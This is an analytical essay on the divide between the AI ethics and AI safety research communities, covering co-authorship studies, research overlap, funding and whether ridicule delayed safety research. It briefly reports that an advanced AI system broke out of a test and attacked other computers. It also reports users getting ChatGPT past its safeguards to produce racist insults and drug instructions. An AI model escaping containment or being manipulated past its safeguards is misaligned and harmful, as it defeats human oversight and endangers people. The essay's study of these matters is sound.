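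Baum advised societalists to start with near-term problems, because AI researchers and officials already cared about them. If researchers got used to asking how their work affected society, they would still be asking when long-term AI became near-term. He compared this habit to norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted. Several companies later cut their ethics teams just as language models became much more capable, which is evidence against him. A norm among researchers may outlast a team, but it doesn't help much if their managers don't share it.

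He also recommended fellowships that would place AI experts in government, where they could help with both near-term and long-term problems. Open Philanthropy later paid for such experts, and critics took this as a sign that people who feared catastrophe had gained too much influence. Whether both sides support such a measure can depend on who pays for it and what the experts work on.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave each side a more selfish reason to read the other's work. They argued that policies and collaborations formed around current problems could greatly affect what happens later, so people concerned with the long term should help shape them. People concerned with the near term could use the other side's forecasts and plans for unlikely events. The first suggestion was more useful in 2019, because rules and institutions tend to last,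 whereas forecasts of AI had a poor record and offered little to someone auditing software used in court.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed a way for the two sides to cooperate without either changing its mind. They borrowed the legal notion of an "incompletely theorized agreement", usually credited to the scholar Cass Sunstein. People make one when they support the same decision for different reasons and leave those reasons unsettled. Judges do this when they agree on who should win a case but not on a general theory of justice. Similarly, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about losing control of AI could both support a law that lets outsiders test a company's models.

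The two communities would agree on testing AI systems only until someone had to specify what the testers should look for. The controls in the 2026 accord between President Trump and six AI companies apparently leave out discrimination, so a coalition would have given the long-term side most of what it wanted and the near-term side very little. This kind of cooperation works best on measures that are useful for any test, such as legal protection for outside auditors.

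In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a definition of AI safety that would remove the boundary between the two communities. Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety research, including ProPublica's work on COMPAS. They acknowledge that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. A broader definition might change who feels welcome at a safety conference, but it wouldn't change the preferences of a funder who cares mainly about extinction.

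### Who wrote papers with whom

These proposals all assumed a real division. Roytburg and Miller measured it by checking who had written papers together. They started with all 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main machine learning and language conferences, FAccT and AIES. (The 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available.)

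They kept papers whose titles or abstracts contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its matched terms that came from the safety list. Papers that scored 1 were classed as safety, those that scored 0 as ethics, and the rest as mixed. Each author was scored in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

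| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers. Homophily, the share of collaborations that joined two people from the same community, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone.

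The overall figure is higher than both of the others because it counts each collaboration between the communities once, while each community's own figure includes all of them in a smaller total. The percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. More than a quarter of safety authors' collaborations, and nearly a third of ethics authors', were therefore with the other community.

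If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one community. The separation is therefore large, but the calculation uses only two groups, although 51% of these authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated the mixed authors. If they excluded them, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors in the network. If they assigned each of them to a side, some of the collaborations counted as within one community involved people who worked on both subjects.

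### Testing the gap against chance

A network can look divided by accident, so Roytburg and Miller compared theirs with two kinds of random network. In the first, they kept every collaboration but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, to test whether any two groups of the same size would look just as separate. In the second, they kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who the collaborators were, to test whether the pattern arose because some people have many more collaborators than others. Neither kind produced homophily as high as in the real network.

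Their other main result is much weaker. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the result is about authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most scientific networks are connected largely through a few prolific people, and the links between safety and ethics depend on such people only slightly more than links between two random groups of the same authors would.

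Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, which suggests that those authors crossed the boundary more than most. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that, after this removal, the top 1% of the remaining authors carried no chains. But the same thing happened in both kinds of random network, so this result is not specific to safety and ethics.

The distances between authors make it even harder to say how separate the two communities were. This table shows the share of author pairs connected by a given number of co-author links.

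| Maximum links | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, the two were within five co-authorship links of each other. Shuffling the labels would have given 21.5%, so there was a gap between the communities. But two ethics authors were even less likely to be that close. Safety researchers formed a fairly tight network, while ethics researchers look more like several smaller groups, perhaps because lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists seldom write papers together.

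The main thing missing from the study is a comparison with other fields. Random mixing is a very low standard, since specialists don't choose their co-authors at random. A lawyer at FAccT and an engineer who trains game-playing programs might never collaborate even if they agreed entirely about AI risk. Homophily of 83% would mean more if it were known to be much lower among, say, computer vision and language researchers.

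The labels are also rough. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also wrongly picked out many others. The language model removed most of these mistakes, and its decisions about which papers to keep matched those of human judges more than 90% of the time. But it did not correct the scores. The safety list included ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring could be counted as mixed because it described how its results were validated. Authors with more papers had more chances to match a word from the other list, so the 51% probably overstates how many people worked in both fields.

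The data begin in 2020, too late to show whether the events of 2014 to 2020 drove the communities apart. They also leave out journals, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The study is good evidence that most collaborations in the early 2020s stayed within one community, but not of how the separation began or how unusual it was.

### Shared subjects, different purposes

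In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. This comparison can show whether the two communities studied similar topics, but not whether they worked together. The ethics papers were everything published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they combined 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), with 1,397 from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organisations.

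Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for each field. One of them then assigned every paper up to three risks and three remedies, first from its own field's lists and then from both fields' lists. A FAccT paper that best fitted a safety category would therefore count as overlap.

The two fields overlapped considerably. Researchers in both worried about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of where data came from, and systems that fail when conditions change. They also tried to learn what people value and build it into machines, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found perhaps the most striking similarity.

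Ethics and safety researchers often had different reasons for studying the same topic. Ethics researchers mostly wanted explanations of AI systems so that people could hold someone responsible after a system failed, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure. On open models, which anyone can download and change, ethics researchers wrote more about accountability and safety researchers wrote more about misuse.

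Some methods hardly crossed between the two communities. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system would affect in designing or judging it, but safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers monitored the written reasoning that some models produce before answering, which had not yet become a subject of ethics research. These gaps are more practical than philosophical. Worrying about superintelligence is no reason to avoid asking affected people what they want, and someone checking a hiring program for bias could learn from reading its reasoning.

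As in the earlier review, safety remedies most often dealt with robustness, which is how well a system copes with attacks and unfamiliar conditions. The typical safety paper is therefore closer to ordinary engineering than the public argument about extinction suggests.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program that converts each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two fields' papers became more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. This could be because safety researchers became more interested in products that many people use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that it could also be an effect of researchers writing with chatbots, which tend to make prose more alike.

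The study's selection of papers affects the measured overlap in both directions. The study counted everything at AIES as ethics, which probably adds some overlap because that conference was set up partly to bring the two sides together. It also left out work described as "sociotechnical safety", which combines safety with social science and would have added more overlap.

### How the safety community reproduced itself

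If the subjects overlapped this much, the separation must have had social causes as well as intellectual ones. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton described the safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They identified four activities that sustained it: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

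They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student interested in AI ethics. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums that discuss the same ideas, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted to the forums. At each step the student meets more people who share the same assumptions, and can end up avoiding FAccT without being told to. A student whose first group had read ProPublica instead might have had a different career.

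Ahmed and colleagues closely studied only the safety community, so their account cannot show whether it was unusually closed. Ethics researchers had their own conferences, institutes and reading lists, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that nobody has studied that community's culture as closely. Other writers have also called the safety community inward-looking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that by working outside universities, safety researchers avoided some of academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths.

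The AI safety community has since become harder to describe as one culture. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, government funding for safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and safety start-ups raised about $268 million from investors who expect a return. Some of the people this money supports, such as government testers and start-up engineers, may never have read a longtermist argument.

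### Hostility and a third camp

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and compared them to the feuding rebel groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thought the joke had too much truth in it, but found the hostility less mutual than he had expected. Demands that the other side talk less came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Safety researchers seldom objected to work on bias and were mostly annoyed at being told to stop their own work. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says openly that his sympathies are mainly with safety.

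His observation may be right, but it doesn't make ethics researchers the more unreasonable side. Unlike safety researchers, they had a reason to complain if they thought the other field was taking their share of attention. Safety researchers could also dismiss present harms more quietly, by ranking them far below extinction.

Häggström added a third group, the "accelerationists", who think the greatest danger is that excessive caution will slow AI down. He named the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun. With three groups, any two can unite against the other, and Häggström found an example or an argument for each combination:

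- **Ethics and accelerationism against safety.** In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Google's Margaret Mitchell) argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark about whether AI was an existential threat.
- **Safety and accelerationism against ethics.** Émile Torres argues that both groups come from the same techno-optimistic movements, and that safety researchers would join the race to superintelligence once they thought they could control it.
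- **Ethics and safety against accelerationism.** Häggström prefers this alliance, because both groups want companies to be more careful.

He supported his choice with an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found ways to make it write racist insults or give instructions for making drugs. Alexander concluded that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it had the same problem, because companies could not control their own systems. This is persuasive about ChatGPT's insults but less so about COMPAS. COMPAS did what its makers intended, and better control does not help people who object to what a company wants.

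The accelerationists also expose a weakness in Baum's realignment. They are societalists too, because they argue that building AI quickly is best for society, rather than that AI is worth building for its own sake, as his intellectualists would argue.

### The factions in 2026

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still divide the field into ethics and safety, though they call this a practical simplification. They distinguish four ways of dealing with the disagreement: attacking the other side's legitimacy, refusing to discuss the differences, working alongside each other without engaging, and "critical bridging", which means cooperating on shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements. They favour critical bridging but accept that confrontation can be useful where compromise would only make weak rules look respectable.

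All four still occur. *The TESCREAL Bundle* is an example of the first, and the separate White House workshops were an early case of the third. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is trying the fourth, although Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers put safety and ethics topics in different tracks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) is the proceedings of another attempt, a meeting that Columbia University helped to organise in San Francisco in November 2024. Its authors include people from AI Now, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Partnership on AI, as well as Deborah Raji, who had audited facial analysis software.

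The labels "near-term" and "long-term" now fit less well than "ethics" and "safety". In 2024 Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" because many experts by then expected the decisive advances within ten years. He also advised safety researchers to talk less about distant generations, since it was simpler to say that AI might kill people who are alive now. Some of the old long-term issues have also moved along Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales. In 2020 the possibility that an advanced AI system would break out of a test and attack other computers was speculative. By 2026 it had happened, and regulators were asking the companies about it.

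Dividing the field into two camps still fairly describes who funds whom and, as far as the available data show, who works with whom, but it is a poor guide to what people want done about the most advanced AI. According to Häggström, safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing AI down until about 2022 because they feared seeming hostile to technology. They now disagree about whether to slow it down. MIRI wants an international halt, while Anthropic, which safety researchers founded, builds some of the most capable models in the world. Gebru and Torres want companies to stop trying to build AGI, so on this question they are closer to MIRI than Anthropic is, though they reject nearly all of MIRI's reasons.

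## Whether the split delayed or redirected safety research

The two communities had separate donors, conferences and company teams, but that doesn't show that either did less work than it would have otherwise. Saying that the split delayed technical safety research means comparing what happened after 2014 with an unobservable history in which nobody called the subject science fiction or a distraction. But there are four plausible explanations for the field's slow start and later direction, and they make different predictions.

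| Explanation | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | Mockery and fear for their careers kept researchers and universities away | Researchers join when the subject becomes respectable, even if AI has not changed |
| Competition | Ethics research took money or people that safety would have had | Donors or researchers switch sides, and safety slows when ethics grows |
| Redirection | Critics pushed safety researchers towards experiments on real systems | The topics change more than the amount of work |
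| Other limits | There were too few trained people and fundable projects, and AI was too weak to study | Funders have money they can't place, and research grows when AI improves |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Ridicule could also cause a shortage of trained people, so those two are hard to separate.

### Counts of papers and researchers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's CSET, has made the broadest counts of AI safety research. *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output roughly quadrupled over each period, but AI research as a whole also grew, and safety made up only about 2% of it in both counts. ETO defines safety very broadly. Algorithmic fairness and gender bias were among the prominent clusters of papers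 it found, so its totals include a good deal of AI ethics and can't show whether one side of the split gained at the other's expense.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a narrower count that fits the question better. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) based on its title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness and general reliability.

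| Conference year | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

The count leaves out workshop papers, reports and forum posts, where much of the early work appeared, so it is a poor measure of how much safety research existed in 2019. It is a better measure of how far the subject had entered mainstream machine learning, which was hardly at all until 2023. Most of the later growth came from researchers outside the safety organisations. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026.

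Headcounts are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, including 300 in technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025, including 600 in technical research. Its graph shows slow growth until 2020 and fast growth afterwards, but any quantity that grows by a steady percentage looks slow at first. One commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI. Going from 30 to 400 in seven years takes growth of about 45% a year, and going from 400 to 1,100 in three years takes about 40%. On those figures, there was no early delay followed by faster percentage growth.

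I would not put much weight on that comparison, though, because the early numbers are so weak.

The analysis assumes that every organisation had always been its current size. It therefore counts a 15-person group under the Montreal professor David Krueger from 2016, when he was only starting his doctorate. Its list of non-technical safety organisations also includes AI Now, though AI Now's founders probably wouldn't describe it that way.

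### Recollections of ridicule

Krueger, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda, has claimed most directly that ridicule caused delay. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was "a taboo topic" and that researchers "feared for their careers" if they discussed it. In his view, this set back public conversations about the risk by years.

Krueger gives the details in a series of posts called *Diary of a Doomer*. In 2013 he began a master's degree at Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. When he told his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. He remembers Bengio blaming the worry, after *Superintelligence* came out, on people who read too much science fiction. An argument on the group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

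Krueger's recollections are weaker evidence than a record made at the time. He was writing more than a decade later, mostly about one laboratory, and he now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. His posts also reprint a message he sent to the mailing list soon after the open letter of January 2015, and it is more hopeful than his recollections. In it, he told his colleagues that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". However, anyone whom ridicule drove away would probably be missing from such recollections, because they went into another subject and had little reason to write about AI safety.

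Some evidence from the time supports him. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) quotes a press report in which Oren Etzioni called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. *The AI Safety Landscape* (Peter, 2016) is a blog post by an investor who gave money to MIRI. He thought Bostrom's book had made people comfortable citing arguments that lacked prestige when MIRI made them. He also doubted that MIRI could have won its recent grant from Open Philanthropy if mainstream researchers had still considered its concerns too far-fetched to discuss.

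But Peter noticed that donations from MIRI's usual supporters had stopped growing. He suspected that people had given partly to support their side against the other, and that this motive weakened as the hostility faded. If he was right, the split brought safety research some money as well as costing it some.

Krueger's account of what happened next is harder to reconcile with ridicule being the main obstacle. By 2016, he writes in *Diary of a Doomer*, open mockery had largely given way to polite indifference. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own research. If mockery had been keeping large numbers of researchers away, many should have joined once it eased, but in 2019 the main conferences accepted only nine safety papers.

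Quieter discouragement continued. Around 2020, Krueger kept meeting students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning, so some of this was probably professors' usual caution about unproven subjects. But some suspicion was specific to safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared it in Transformer to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

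The clearest effect was on what safety organisations said in public. Farquhar's review on AI Impacts found little work on outreach, largely because organisations were "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issues badly. Häggström likewise observed that safety researchers hardly dared to propose slowing AI down before about 2022. The evidence that ridicule delayed public discussion of catastrophic risk is therefore fairly strong. Ridicule probably also delayed technical research to some extent, but the evidence for that is weaker.

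### Projects, people and weak AI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had trouble finding things to fund. Karnofsky saw few "truly 'shovel-ready' giving opportunities" and wrote that the organisation was short of staff time relative to its money. He thought the organisation might need a long time before it could recommend large grants.

The Future of Life Institute had the opposite experience a year earlier, when applicants to its competition requested, by GiveWell's count, about 15 times what Farquhar estimated the whole field spent in 2016. Many researchers were evidently willing to propose work on "robust and beneficial" AI, but that phrase covered much ordinary computer science, which is why Open Philanthropy later worried about relabelled work. The field was short of people who wanted to work on catastrophic risk in particular and whom a funder could trust to do it well.

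Ridicule may have helped cause that shortage. Karnofsky wrote that the culture and institutions of machine learning gave researchers little incentive to engage with the risks. This is a milder problem than a taboo, but it would discourage young academics from choosing the subject in much the same way.

Asking what ended the shortage helps separate the two explanations. Krueger has every reason to stress the taboo, yet in *Diary of a Doomer* he attributes the surge of interest from 2020 to language models. GPT-3 had abilities that took specialised skill to draw out, so getting a model to do what people wanted became a practical and commercially valuable problem. He says the taboo around extinction persisted through those years. Interest in alignment therefore grew while some of the stigma remained, as we would expect if other limits had caused the shortage.

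The much larger rise in 2024 may reflect improvements in the technology, the subject's new respectability, or both. ChatGPT appeared a few months before Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, and researchers wrote nearly all of the 2024 papers after both events, so counting papers can't separate the effects.

Some of the work also could not have started sooner for technical reasons. The 2017 experiments on human preferences needed programs that could learn Atari games, and later ones needed language models that could write a readable summary. Even if more researchers had been willing in 2010, they would have had neither. AI's limited abilities and a shortage of suitable people explain the timing of the growth better than ridicule does. The case for this is moderately strong, and would be stronger if anyone had counted conference papers before 2019.

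Safety research is no longer short of people in the same way. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

### Whether each side took from the other

There is little sign that ethics research slowed safety research. The two fields had mostly different donors, and safety spending roughly doubled in 2016, the year of ProPublica's investigation and Crawford's article. Safety's share of conference papers also rose in the years after FAT* began. Farquhar noticed in 2017 that many people were moving into near-term AI policy, but they came from outside the safety community.

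Competition from ethics is a weak explanation for delay in safety research. The main uncertainty is what students would have chosen. Someone who began a doctorate on fairness in 2017 might have chosen safety if fairness had not been available, and no one seems to have surveyed students about this. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stayed within one community, but co-authorship can't show what people would have studied instead. Many of the lawyers and sociologists at FAccT would probably not have worked on reward hacking even without the ethics field.

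When critics developed the argument that safety research distracted from ethics research, safety was too small to have taken much away from it. From 2019 to 2022, the three machine learning conferences accepted 114 safety papers out of about 16,000. Ethics researchers meanwhile built two conferences of their own, which had published 1,770 papers by July 2025, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. That total suggests ethics research was not severely short of resources, though it doesn't show how many papers there would have been without safety research.

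The argument has become more plausible since then. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and a department that hires a safety researcher may not have another post for someone who studies bias. Government advisers and congressional fellows also have limited time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but they compared the contents of papers, not budgets or appointments. The evidence is mostly against the claim that safety work slowed ethics work before 2020, and nobody has properly tested whether it has done so since 2023.

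### Whether critics changed the subject

The content of safety research changed. MIRI did most of the technical work in 2014, and according to Farquhar its agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. The conference papers from 2019 to 2026 in the LessWrong count look very different from that work.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 298 |
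| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) | 286 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |

Agent foundations, the kind of mathematics MIRI began with, accounts for about 1% of the 2,328 safety papers. Much of that work appears on forums instead of at conferences, but even if the true number were ten times higher, there would still be far more papers on alignment training.

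It is less clear that critics caused the change. Krueger says that safety entered the mainstream in a "sanitized" version that left out extinction, and "Concrete Problems" did set superintelligence aside in its opening pages. Peter noticed in 2016 that MIRI had moved somewhat towards mainstream researchers' view of how AI would develop. But deep learning would have attracted safety researchers even if nobody had mocked them, because it had become the most likely route to advanced AI and offered working systems, which are easier to study than imaginary ones.

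Krueger, who had worked on reward models, was uneasy about the result because he thought they did little to make AI trustworthy. He feared a "ditch of danger", in which companies could align AI well enough to make it very useful but not well enough to make it safe. As a machine learning researcher, he also found it hard to distinguish safety research from work on making AI more capable.

There is strong evidence that safety research was redirected, but only moderate evidence that the critics influenced the change. The critics probably affected how researchers presented their work more than which systems they chose to study.

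### The comparison with nanotechnology

Nanotechnology had a similar dispute about its long-term future. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Selin (2006) contrasts two sets of expectations: some researchers expected drug-delivery systems that used sensors made of tiny wires, while others expected small machines that would eat cancer cells in the blood. The best-known fear was "grey goo", a mass of machines multiplying out of control.

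Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) argues that speculative claims helped legitimize the field, and that people later shifted the meaning of "nanotechnology" towards present-day work so that it could begin to deliver results. Baum cites this history as a parallel to AI. In his summary, a mainstream majority sought attention and funding for existing and near-term nanotechnology at the expense of the long-term kind. By 2004, according to the historian McCray, American federal agencies were giving out almost a billion dollars a year for nanotechnology.

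The parallel with nanotechnology holds in at least one important respect, because in both fields a dramatic vision attracted interest that working scientists then found embarrassing. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, studied how people in American nanotechnology framed the boundary between science and fiction. *Bounding an emerging technology*, on Drexler's dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley, points out that deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology affects who receives funding. What counts as "AI safety" has shifted in a similar way, since a company can now apply the term to making a chatbot follow instructions.

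The comparison with nanotechnology fails in other respects. The mainstream nanotechnologists were building the technology, so their counterparts in AI are people like Andrew Ng rather than critics like Crawford. Drexler's supporters also had no donor like Moskovitz or Musk. AI safety could grow on private money while public agencies showed little interest. AI companies then hired safety researchers, some of whom founded their own companies.

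The largest difference between the two cases is that AI improved quickly enough to change Bengio's mind. Nobody has built Drexler's self-copying factories, so his critics never had to reconsider. Nanotechnology therefore shows that a mainstream field can prosper even if it abandons its founding vision, but not whether Drexler's research would have succeeded with more support.

### How long a delay could have been

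Farquhar's figures for safety spending rise from $1.75 million in 2014 to a forecast $10.5 million in 2017, a sixfold increase. A rough way to bound the effect of a late start on spending is to assume that the same growth would have begun a year sooner without the ridicule. The result depends on how much the field was already spending in 2013, which his figures do not cover.

| Year | Farquhar's estimate | Growth a year sooner, from $1.75 million in 2013 | Growth a year sooner, from $1.4 million in 2013 |
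|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $3.28 million | $2.62 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $6.56 million | $5.25 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $10.5 million | $8.4 million |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | – | – |

If spending in 2013 was the same as in 2014, the field reaches its 2017 size exactly one year early. If 2013 spending was a fifth lower than in 2014, and spending continued to grow by 60% a year after 2016, it gets there about six months early. Both estimates assume that there were capable people and useful projects for extra money to fund. If there were not, because AI was still too weak, the gain falls towards zero.

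In the more generous case, the field spends an extra $8.75 million by the end of 2016. At Farquhar's rough figure of $300,000 a year for a company researcher, that would pay for about 29 years of one researcher's work. The 600 technical researchers working in 2025 did that much work in about 18 days.

That comparison understates the value of early work, because the first researchers chose problems and trained successors. OpenAI used the method from the 2017 preference experiments in a product five years later. But GiveWell had recognised in 2015 that early efforts could prove redundant if others did the most important work once the risks were closer and easier to understand. Commercial demand for obedient chatbots might well have produced something like preference training anyway, though nobody can say how much later.

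The delay could have been longer than a year. Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, and safety spending began growing rapidly in 2015. If ridicule explains that entire gap, it delayed the field by about three years. That is a generous upper limit, because researchers also needed time to notice that deep learning worked, learn to use it and find a safety problem they could test on it.
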